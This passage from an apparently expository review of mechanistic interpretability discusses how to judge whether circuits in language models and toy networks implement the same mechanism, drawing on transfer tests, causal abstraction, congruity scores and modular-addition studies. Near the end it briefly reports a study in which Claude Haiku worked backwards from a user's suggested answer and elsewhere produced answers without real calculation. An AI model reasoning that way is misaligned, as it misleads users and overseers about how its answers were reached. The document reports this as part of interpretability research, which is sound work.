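They call this mismatch "phantom specialization". The likely cause is redundancy. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC has to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

The averages hide an asymmetry. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. That seems plausible, but it means that transfer in one direction isn't enough to call two circuits the same, because a circuit large enough to include most of the model would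 transfer to almost anything.

### The shared core

If the circuits are versions of one mechanism, their shared edges should account for most of their accuracy. In the 1.4B model, the edges that ACDC chose in all five conditions recovered only 13.7% of a full circuit's accuracy. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues included every edge that ACDC chose in at least three of the five conditions, they closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all four models above 70M parameters.

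The edges common to all five conditions also connect the heads we would expect from earlier research, which found that models copy sequences with two kinds of head. One attends to the previous token. The other, an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the part common to all five conditions.

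Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested edges outside this common part, but the result is harder to interpret. They call an edge band-specific if ACDC chose it in only one condition. They added such edges to the common ones and compared the gain in accuracy on the edges' own band with the average gain on the other bands. In the 1.4B model the gains were 0.756 and 0.733, a ratio of 97%, and the lowest ratio in any model was 81%. But they also report that band-specific edges contribute almost nothing once the widely shared ones are present. In all five models, the own-band gain equals the whole accuracy gap between the common edges and a full circuit, to two decimal places. The added edges therefore probably included some that several bands share, which would help several bands. This doesn't affect the table above, which compares whole circuits.

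### How small a difference the test can detect

Circuits performed better on their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and this advantage was statistically significant in all five models. The circuits therefore count as the same motif at a tolerance of three points, but not at a tolerance of one. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and could easily miss smaller ones.

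Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that even this small advantage comes from how they disabled the rest of the model, which was to replace its values with ones from corrupted prompts. The advantage disappeared when they set the values to zero instead, but this also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for an advantage to appear. The models worked better when the values were set to their average. The advantage was then not significant in any model, but the estimates for the three largest rose to between about 5 and 7 points, so I would not rule out a small real difference.

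To check that they could detect a large difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two separate mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. Before extracting any circuits, the researchers confirmed by ablation that in six of them, copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

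So the test can distinguish between copying and memory. It may not distinguish between two ways of copying that use many of the same heads, and the mechanisms in a pretrained model would probably be less separate than those in these small models.

Results were similar on a second task, in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. Another 75 circuits transferred well between bands, with ratios of 94% to 99% on the measure used above for added edges. The 410M model was the only one whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. The asymmetry between rare and common words went the other way in four of the five models, which supports the idea that it depended on circuit size in the copying task.

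### Swapping the final state

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions that did not depend on the extracted circuits. They took the model's internal state at the last token of one prompt and put it into a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

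The swap's success shows that the bands store the answer in a compatible form, but it is weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way. The swap worked best in roughly the last fifth of the layers, where the state may already contain the answer. Copying a finished answer from one prompt to another would work whatever steps produced it.

The same paper reports one difference between frequency bands that seems real. The model's prediction settled 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for common words, but 78% to 90% of the way through for rare ones. Word frequency therefore helps predict when the answer appears, though it is nearly useless for predicting which circuit will work.

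### Keeping edges or keeping components

The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections we leave active. Suppose a circuit uses one of an attention head's fifty outgoing connections. An edge-level test keeps that connection and disables the other forty-nine. A source-level test keeps all fifty because the head belongs to the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the edges common to all five conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, source-level accuracy was higher than accuracy on the other test by 0.22 in the 70M model and by 0.85 in the 1.4B model. In the larger model, nearly all the apparent success came from connections that ACDC had not selected. Two circuits that shared only a few components could pass each other's source-level tests in the same way. Passing would show that those components have useful connections somewhere, but not that the circuits use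 the same ones.

### What a transfer test would add to the prompt families

Franco and colleagues found that their circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small divided by name order, but they did not run a transfer test on them. There is better reason to expect two mechanisms here than for the frequency bands, because the split is much cleaner and name order, unlike word frequency, changes the structure of the prompt. But a clean structural split still doesn't show that the circuits would fail on each other's prompts.

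We could test whether the families differ in function by running the circuits for one name order on prompts with the other. They would differ if accuracy collapsed, while circuits swapped between prompts with the same order continued to work. If accuracy held up, the families might still differ, because head (9,9) appears in both but receives different signals, and keeping a connection keeps every signal that travels along it. An edge-level test could therefore succeed even if the head relied on different information in each case. To test for that difference, we would have to keep only the signals found for one name order and remove the others from the same connections.

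A swap could test the interpretation more directly. If (9,9) finds the recipient by a signal meaning "second item in a pair", we could strengthen that signal at the second name and the final "to" on prompts where the recipient comes first. The model should then tend to give the wrong name. A specific error like this is harder to predict correctly by chance than a general fall in accuracy.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) evaluates the standard indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small on prompt variants that can repeat the recipient's name as well as the giver's. In the original prompts, only the giver's name appears twice, and part of the circuit suppresses attention to repeated names. If both names appear twice, repetition alone no longer identifies the wrong answer, so a circuit that still succeeds must also be using something else.

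### Grammar and reasoning

Transfer tests can also compare tasks. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied five formal tasks, which require correct linguistic form (such as making a verb agree with its subject), and five functional tasks, which require reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. Neuroscientists have argued that the human brain handles the two types separately, and Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

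They measured how much of a model's behaviour a circuit preserves by its faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*_C − *m*_∅) / (*m* − *m*_∅)

Here *m* is the full model's score on the task, *m*_∅ is its score on corrupted prompts, and *m*_C is its score when everything outside the circuit takes its value from a corrupted prompt. If *m* = 0.8, *m*_∅ = −0.6 and *m*_C = 0.59, then *F* = 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that reached this level and ran it on the other tasks.

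Edge overlap didn't separate formal tasks from functional ones. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs. Clustering the tasks by overlap mixed the two groups. Every circuit included every MLP layer, and most of the edges common to all tasks connected one MLP layer to another. Ignoring this common part barely changed the overlaps.

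Clustering by faithfulness worked better. Tasks fell into the same cluster if similar circuits could perform them, and all five formal tasks ended up together. Two closely related functional tasks, about capitals and countries, formed a separate cluster. The separation between formal and functional tasks became clearer when Hanna and colleagues used whole components or individual neurons instead of edges. The clustering procedure did not use the labels "formal" and "functional", so the separation is some evidence that the distinction corresponds to something in the models.

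But transfer was very low. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between the groups. A circuit that recovers about a tenth of another task's performance doesn't implement the same mechanism under any reasonable tolerance. The clusters show which tasks are relatively similar, but cataloguing either group as a single motif would be a mistake. Circuit size also influenced the results, since some of the largest circuits were among the best at other tasks.

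Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a valid measure of similarity because it accounts for how much each part matters. Suppose two circuits have ten edges each and share nine, so their Jaccard similarity is 9/11, or about 0.82. If the edge missing from one circuit is the other's only route to the output, the circuit without it will fail completely at the other's task, even though overlap counts that edge the same as any other. In contrast, the copying circuits can perform each other's tasks with an overlap of only 0.37. We therefore can't tell from overlap alone whether two circuits can perform each other's tasks.

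### When an intervention hides a difference

Similar effects can still come from different mechanisms, partly because models have backup components. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled important attention heads, other heads partly compensated by contributing more. If a model uses head A on one prompt, with head B as a backup, but doesn't use head A on another prompt, disabling head A can leave both answers unchanged, so the two prompts match on that test.

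We can reduce this problem by disabling A and B together, or by checking whether B becomes more active when A is gone. A transfer test also helps, but only if the backup is outside the circuit, because the test disables everything there. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their models contain several independent mechanisms for copying or one mechanism with several equally good descriptions. They would need to disable several circuits in combination to find out.

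Strong injections are also hard to interpret, because a feature at six times its usual activation may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and the response may reveal little about how the model normally works. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that high strengths are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism and must outweigh the rest. It also seems unlikely that a merely disrupted model would produce "Sacramento" rather than some unrelated word. Still, a swap that works only at high strength shows that the model *can* use a route, but not how much it normally relies on it. The Dallas graph has shortcuts that bypass Texas, and a strong enough California injection might override them even if they normally contributed most to the answer. It would help to inject unrelated features at the same strength for comparison, and to report results across the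 full range of strengths rather than only one that succeeds.

A model can also reach the same output by different routes even when it has no backup mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through quite different internal computations. An intervention near the output is unlikely to distinguish such computations. If we replaced "say Austin" with "say Sacramento", the model would probably answer "Sacramento" whether it had gone through Texas or straight from Dallas to Austin. Replacing Texas with California is a better test because it changes an intermediate step, and the model still has to work out the capital.

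## Evidence from proofs and small networks

The proposed algorithm finds the state and then its capital, and swapping California for Texas tests one of those steps. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a whole algorithm correctly summarises a network. We could use it to define two subgraphs as doing the same thing when one algorithm correctly summarises both. Proofs and experiments on very small networks show why this is harder than it sounds.

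### When an algorithm summarises a network

The theory treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones. For the capital prompts, the variables might be the city, the state and the capital. We also need a map *τ* that translates the network's activity into values of these variables. The algorithm is a correct summary if it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm:

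*τ*(network after intervention *i*) = algorithm after the intervention that corresponds to *i*

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use an algorithm for indirect objects with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" has the order ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Juana. If some part of the network carries this variable, replacing that part's activity with its activity on an ABAB prompt should change the answer to Kristi. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such replacements after which the network and the algorithm agree.

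### Many algorithms for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network has only one correct summary. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Both give the correct output for every input, but their intermediate values differ.

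The network is small enough to try every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that fit their activations, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from only two algorithms, and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

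The median number of labelled circuits that could explain a network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model performs far more than four tasks, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations, but nobody can list all its circuits to check.

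Part of this abundance comes from binary labels. A neuron may have a different activation for each of the four possible inputs, so the cutoff between "0" and "1" can go in several places. With three possible cutoffs for each of six neurons, there could be 3⁶ = 729 labellings. A description that kept the actual values would avoid some of this ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible when they put the same algorithm in different neurons, which matters when comparing subgraphs by shared features but not by functional role. Still, both algorithms they tested fit the same network perfectly.

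This makes it unclear what it means for two subgraphs to implement the same algorithm. If sharing one algorithm is enough, a subgraph can match two others that don't match each other, which is the same problem we have with tolerances. If subgraphs must fit all the same algorithms, very few may match.

### When the map does the work

Most studies require the map to be linear, which means that each variable corresponds to certain directions in the network's activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Without some such limit, the theorem mentioned earlier applies, and any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. Sutter and colleagues prove this for interchange interventions, under four further assumptions:

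- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The assumptions suggest why the result holds. Since no layer loses information, a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from any layer. The map, rather than the network, can then carry out the algorithm's computation and select a pattern of activity that gives the required output.

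Such maps can be hard to find, but Sutter and colleagues trained several, using reversible neural networks. With an eight-layer map, the ABAB–ABBA algorithm fitted Pythia-410M almost perfectly at every stage of training, starting from random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to two smaller Pythia models that never learn the task. But for an algorithm that compares vectors, accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because the map was too small.

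Linear maps were better at distinguishing a network that can do the task from one that can't. For Pythia-410M, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. So a good linear fit is some evidence that the network can do the task. But networks may represent some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it.

The criterion of equivalent intervention effects therefore needs a limit on the mapping between two subgraphs, or almost any pair could pass. Attribution graphs already limit the mapping, because the transcoder fixes the features before anyone proposes an algorithm. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, they could choose which features to include, but they couldn't invent a new way to read the activations.

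### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to this lack of uniqueness by comparing sets of networks. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. From this they derive a score, congruity, that we can compute without knowing either algorithm. Suppose we make a variant of one model that still works in the same way as the original. If a second model also works in that way, the variant should be no easier to recognise as related to the original than the second model is.

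To compare models *h*₁ and *h*₂:

1. Make a variant of each model by changing only components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Run the models and their variants on the same inputs and record their internal activations.
3. Measure how far *h*₁ is from its own variant and from *h*₂. The distance is the error that remains when a linear map predicts one set of activations from the other, in both directions. Add 1 to a running total *s* if *h*₁ is at least as close to its own variant, and 0 otherwise.
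4. Do the same for *h*₂, comparing its own variant with *h*₁.
5. Repeat for *n* rounds and compute

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

Congruity is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant (*s* = 2*n*) and 1 if its own variant is closer half the time (*s* = *n*). Ten rounds give 20 comparisons, so if a model's own variant is closer in 14 of them, congruity is 1 − |1.4 − 1| = 0.6.

A weakness of the formula is that the two halves of the total can cancel out. Suppose *h*₁ is always closer to its own variants, while the variants of *h*₂ are so diverse that *h*₂ is always closer to *h*₁ than to them. Then *s* = *n* and congruity is 1, although we could tell *h*₁ and *h*₂ apart every time by starting from *h*₁. Reporting the two halves separately would be safer.

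Sun and Toneva tested the score on a task with known algorithms, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four of which begin by sorting the list. One of these four then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, which fails if any number appears twice. The other two algorithms look for duplicates without sorting, for example by replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count repeats. They hard-coded each algorithm as a transformer and then trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and two to eight attention heads. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

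Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also captured a broader similarity that Sun and Toneva had not built into it. The 0.43 may include each algorithm's score against itself, which would overstate how alike the different sorting algorithms are. The test may also be easier than it would be in practice, because Sun and Toneva trained the variants to respond to interventions as the hard-coded original does. This training could make their activations more alike than those of networks that had learned the same algorithm independently.

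They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on identifying indirect objects. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in the small and medium GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made variants by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those from a prompt with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way.

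Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect activations to algorithms. Let *d*_A be the distance between two interpretations, meaning the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Let *d*_R be the distance between the models' activations, and let *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ be the greatest distance between two implementations of each interpretation. Leaving out error terms,

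*d*_R / (*L* + 1) ≤ *d*_A ≤ *d*_R + *κ*₁ + *κ*₂

where *L* limits how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes. If the activations are far apart, the interpretations must differ. If they are close, the interpretations could still be far apart when *κ*₁ or *κ*₂ is large. A broad role such as "recall a fact" has very diverse implementations, so similar activations are weakest as evidence for the most abstract motifs.

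### From two models to two prompts

The procedure compares two models on the same inputs, so we would have to change it to compare the Dallas and Oakland subgraphs, which come from one model on two inputs. A linear map can turn any single pattern of activity into any other, so a match based on one prompt for each subgraph would not be evidence that they share a motif. We would need many prompts of each type, a rule for pairing them, and some held-out pairs to test the map. Pairing prompts about cities with prompts about company founders would already assume a good deal about which parts of the two tasks correspond.

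We would also need a baseline, because two computations in one model share its weights and probably much of their activity. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's circuit for identifying parts of speech with its activity when it predicts the next token of ordinary text, and found a congruity of 0.48. Congruity was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they expected to depend more on grammar. A score of 0.48 between two prompt types might therefore only reflect the shared model.

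Sun and Toneva explain that the level of detail at which congruity compares two models depends entirely on which changes we allow when making variants. If we change only components outside the Dallas circuit, every variant still goes through Texas. If we also allow swapping one state for another, a version that goes through California is a variant of the Dallas computation, so Dallas and Oakland match by construction. With this procedure, we don't have to describe the algorithm, but we still have to decide which differences to ignore.

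### How many interventions a claim needs

However we define sameness, we have to test it with a limited number of experiments. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out how many are necessary. They first prove that behaviour alone does not determine mechanism. They built two small networks, one with feedback and one without, that give the same outputs for every input at a chosen delay, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output can tell them apart. If we also record one internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1.

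Trained networks that behave alike can also have circuits of different sizes. He and colleagues define a circuit's size as the smallest number of components that carry the answer. A set of components carries the answer if interchange interventions on it produce the other input's answer more than 90% of the time. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All were 100% accurate, but the circuit had two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one. Three language models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the circuit had two attention heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models.

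A difference in size is only weak evidence of a different mechanism, because size depends on a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the best pair of heads succeeds 90.1% of the time in one model and 89.9% in another, the circuits differ in size although the models are almost the same. At a threshold of 95%, one language model's circuit went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with different edges could perform each other's function.

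To certify a claim about a mechanism, with a probability of at most *α* of certifying it if it is false, we need on average at least

*N* = ln(1/*α*) / *D*

interventions. Here *D* measures how much each intervention tells us, on average, about whether we are looking at the real mechanism or at the most similar one for which the claim is false. Suppose we claim that a set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and its true success rate is *p*. Then

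*D* = *p* ln(*p*/0.9) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.1)

With *α* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.95, *D* is 0.0167 and we need at least 180 interventions. If *p* is 0.91 instead, *D* falls to 0.00057 and we need more than 5,200. Reducing the gap between the success rate and the threshold to a fifth of its size therefore requires almost 30 times as many interventions. For small gaps, the number required grows as the inverse square of the gap.

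He and colleagues came within a factor of 3.5 to 19 of this minimum in a recurrent network and in GPT-2 models. They then tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them with between 32 and 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of these, the number of interventions fell within the range they had registered in advance. The more common method estimates a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and compares it with the threshold. When claims were false by half a percentage point, that method still accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts.

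### What it costs to certify a match

The same formula applies to a claim that two subgraphs are the same. No number of interventions can certify that they respond identically, because there are always mechanisms with slightly different responses that are arbitrarily hard to distinguish from identical ones, which makes *D* zero. We can only certify that the responses differ by less than some tolerance *ε*.

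Suppose an intervention changes the answer on a proportion *p* of prompts of each type. If we divide our trials equally between the types, then for small *ε*

*D* ≈ *ε*² / (8*p*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.05, certifying a match to within 10 percentage points takes at least 220 interventions, and to within 2 points about 5,400. These counts are for a single kind of intervention. If the criterion covers 50 kinds, the responses have to match for every one of them, and a tolerance of 2 points takes about 270,000 interventions in total.

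Showing that two subgraphs differ can take much less work than showing that they match, because one kind of intervention with clearly different effects is enough. Similarly, in work by He and colleagues, certifying that some pair of heads carries the answer required only one good pair, while certifying that no pair does meant ruling out every pair in the model, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Evidence for splitting a motif in a catalogue will therefore tend to be easier to find than evidence for keeping it whole.

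This extra work is needed because a motif is supposed to cover prompts that nobody has tried. Comparing two particular prompts doesn't require it, since the model responds the same way each time we repeat an intervention.

### One algorithm or two for modular addition

Experts can study the same small networks in great detail and still disagree about how many algorithms they have found. The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, so that 8 + 10 = 6 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that such networks learn at least two different algorithms.

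Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, much as in the helix account of ordinary addition. The clock algorithm adds the numbers' angles, as in that account. To do this, the network must multiply, which attention makes possible.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, and the midpoint of 3 and 3 is 3. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, so the network can find the answer from the line. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8. Networks solve this problem by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

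For numbers *a* and *b*, the two algorithms score a possible answer *c* as follows, where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm makes the correct answer's score depend on how far apart *a* and *b* are. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the score varied with this distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. They also measured whether small changes to the representations of *a* and *b* affected the output in the same way. The effects had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary-attention network. When they removed all but one circle, the constant-attention network failed completely at certain distances between *a*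 and *b*, while the ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Zhong and colleagues therefore relied mainly on whether interventions had equivalent effects, and counted two algorithms because the networks responded differently to the same changes.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, count only one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. They argue that networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network combines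 many neurons to single out the answer.

They accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute these groups in very different ways. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. They count circuits with the same functional role as the same, and at that level of description the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured don't matter.

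Both ways of counting can support predictions, but about different properties. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network works as they describe, the number of different circles it needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs, so their single category supports predictions about the number of circles. It can't be used to predict whether a network will make more mistakes when *a* and *b* are far apart on a circle. Zhong and colleagues' division is more useful for that.

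Part of the disagreement is factual. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that trained networks don't use the clock algorithm at all. They examined the inputs to the neurons in the first MLP layer of networks trained by Zhong and colleagues. In both the clock network and the pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, rather than the ring expected from the clock algorithm.

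This is good evidence that the clock network's first layer works differently from how Zhong and colleagues described it. It doesn't explain why the two networks responded so differently to changes in their inputs, and networks that share a first layer could still differ in later layers. Comparing the shapes of representations doesn't settle how many motifs there are either. In a plain MLP that received the two numbers side by side, the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that the disc is a projection of the torus and treat both as one family, but someone who required the shapes to match exactly would count two.

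### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks used the same algorithm. The algorithm assigns matrices to permutations so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to applying one permutation after the other. The networks differed in which sets of matrices they used. Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for "weak universality" and against "strong universality". In the terms used here, the networks had the same functional role but different features.

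Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same experimental setup for lists of five and six items and found a different algorithm. In their account, the networks sort permutations into subsets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put item 1 in fifth place, and groups of neurons detect whether the combined permutation belongs to a given coset. For five items, there are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each item in each place, and knowing which of them contain a permutation is enough to identify it among the 120 possibilities.

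Both groups think that one algorithm covers all the networks, but they disagree about what the networks have in common. Chughtai and colleagues rely partly on the fact that their matrices account well for the neurons' activations. That can't settle the disagreement, because the matrices and the subsets are mathematically related, and a description in terms of one may fit activity organised by the other. Stander and colleagues also tested their account by intervening on the networks, which gives it stronger support. But the XOR networks show that more than one account can pass such tests.

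McCracken and colleagues propose that the subsets in permutation networks and the sets of nearby numbers in modular addition are instances of one pattern. They conjecture that networks trained on any other mathematical group (a set of operations that can be combined and undone, as permutations can) also show this pattern. They had not tested groups between the two extremes of modular addition and permutations. Training networks on such groups would be a fair test of the proposed category, because the conjecture specifies in advance what the neurons should respond to.

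## Evidence from labels given by people and by language models

McCracken and colleagues could count clock and pizza circuits as one algorithm because they compared what the circuits do rather than how they do it. For modular addition, we can give a mathematical definition of what a circuit does. In a language model, we usually rely on labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital", written by a person or another language model. Labels let us match subgraphs that have no features in common, but they can reflect what the annotator expected to find.

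### Roles depend on a chosen capacity

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave the standard account of this kind of role in "Functional Analysis" (1975). We start with something a system can do, which he calls a capacity, and explain it by simpler things that the system's parts can do. The function of part *x* in system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis *A* of the capacity *C*, if

- *x* can do *F* in *s*, and
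- *A* adequately explains how *s* does *C*, partly by appealing to *x*'s ability to do *F*.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Its function is to pump if we want to explain circulation, but the sound also matters if we want to explain how a doctor can detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope.

The definition doesn't mention what *x* is made of, so one motif can have instances built from quite different features. For example, features for Texas and features for a novel can both have the function of linking the thing named in a question to the answer. But somebody has to choose *C*, just as they have to choose the purpose of a classification. The Texas and California steps have the same function in answering questions about state capitals, but not in recalling facts about Texas.

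Cummins also held that an analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the capacity being explained and different in kind from it. By this standard "say Austin" is a weak label, because it attributes the output "Austin" to a part that promotes "Austin". Finding the state and then its capital is a better analysis, since neither step alone answers the question.

Other philosophers define function by history. On their view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping is why animals have hearts, and training would determine a feature's function regardless of the analyst's interests. But an attribution graph contains no record of training, so anyone who labels one is using something closer to Cummins's account.

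### Labelling by hand

An annotator reads text examples that activate a feature and checks which output tokens the feature promotes. She then groups features that seem to do the same job, names each group, and draws an arrow wherever one group strongly affects another.

A person who labels a feature from a single prompt can mislabel it. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that is active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it looks like a detector for that word. On other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so they labelled it "say capital".

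Some features also represent a meaning that the prompt doesn't use. Patel and colleagues found a feature in their own Dallas graph that responds to "capital" in the financial sense. An annotator could put it in the "capital" supernode because it responds to a word in the prompt, or leave it out because that sense has nothing to do with Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". They choose labels and supernodes before they measure the effects of interventions, so they can't regroup features to fit the results. An annotator could still form groups with a mechanism already in mind, since she has seen both the prompt and the answer.

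They acknowledge this problem in their study of unfaithful reasoning. They asked Haiku for the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. When the prompt included an answer the user had supposedly worked out, the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer, and they labelled this "motivated reasoning". In another case they saw no sign of a calculation and labelled the response "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They say they had a clear guess about what they would find, and they leave open whether either kind of reasoning has a signature that recurs across prompts.

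Their list of components and structures that they commonly observed includes:

- input, abstract and output features, usually in that order along a path
- convergent paths and shortcuts
- features "smeared" across neighbouring tokens
- long-range connections, which skip layers

The list mixes criteria for sameness. The first entry is a set of roles, the second and fourth describe connections, and the third depends on finding the same feature at several tokens. Anyone using the list as a motif catalogue would have to switch criteria between entries.

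### What automated labelling takes for granted

An automated method can apply the same rules to every graph, but people still have to write those rules. Birardi and Paulo define four roles and give a feature the first one whose rule it fits. A "dictionary" feature responds to the same content word on at least 80% of its test prompts. A "say X" feature responds to function words such as "is" just before the concept X, and must be in layer 7 or later. A "relationship" feature is active across much of the prompt. Most of the rest are "concept" features, which respond to several related words. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the cutoffs on pilot graphs and then kept them unchanged.

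A language model writes the test prompts, called probes, around the concepts it predicts will matter, such as Texas and Austin. Each feature takes its name from a word in these prompts. A feature can therefore be named "Texas" only if some probe mentions Texas, and a step that the probes don't cover is unlikely to get a suitable name.

To see whether four is a natural number of roles, they clustered about 8,000 features using the measurements that the rules use. Three methods gave 8, 10 and 13 as the best number of groups. When they set the number to four, the groups matched their roles with an adjusted Rand index of about 0.51, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 is the level expected by chance. The roles therefore correspond to a coarse pattern in the data. This test can't reveal a role that the measurements don't capture.

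Patel and colleagues specify more of their categories in written instructions. They have GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and its effect on output tokens, then group the descriptions. The instructions distinguish input, output and abstract features, much as the first entry in the list above does. Under these instructions, GPT-5 mini should also avoid most groups based on grammar, favor groups that connect to other groups, and keep intermediate reasoning steps. During grouping, it receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens.

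These instructions are reasonable if the aim is a readable graph. But they favour graphs that look like a chain of concepts leading from question to answer, so we couldn't use the results to estimate how common such chains are.

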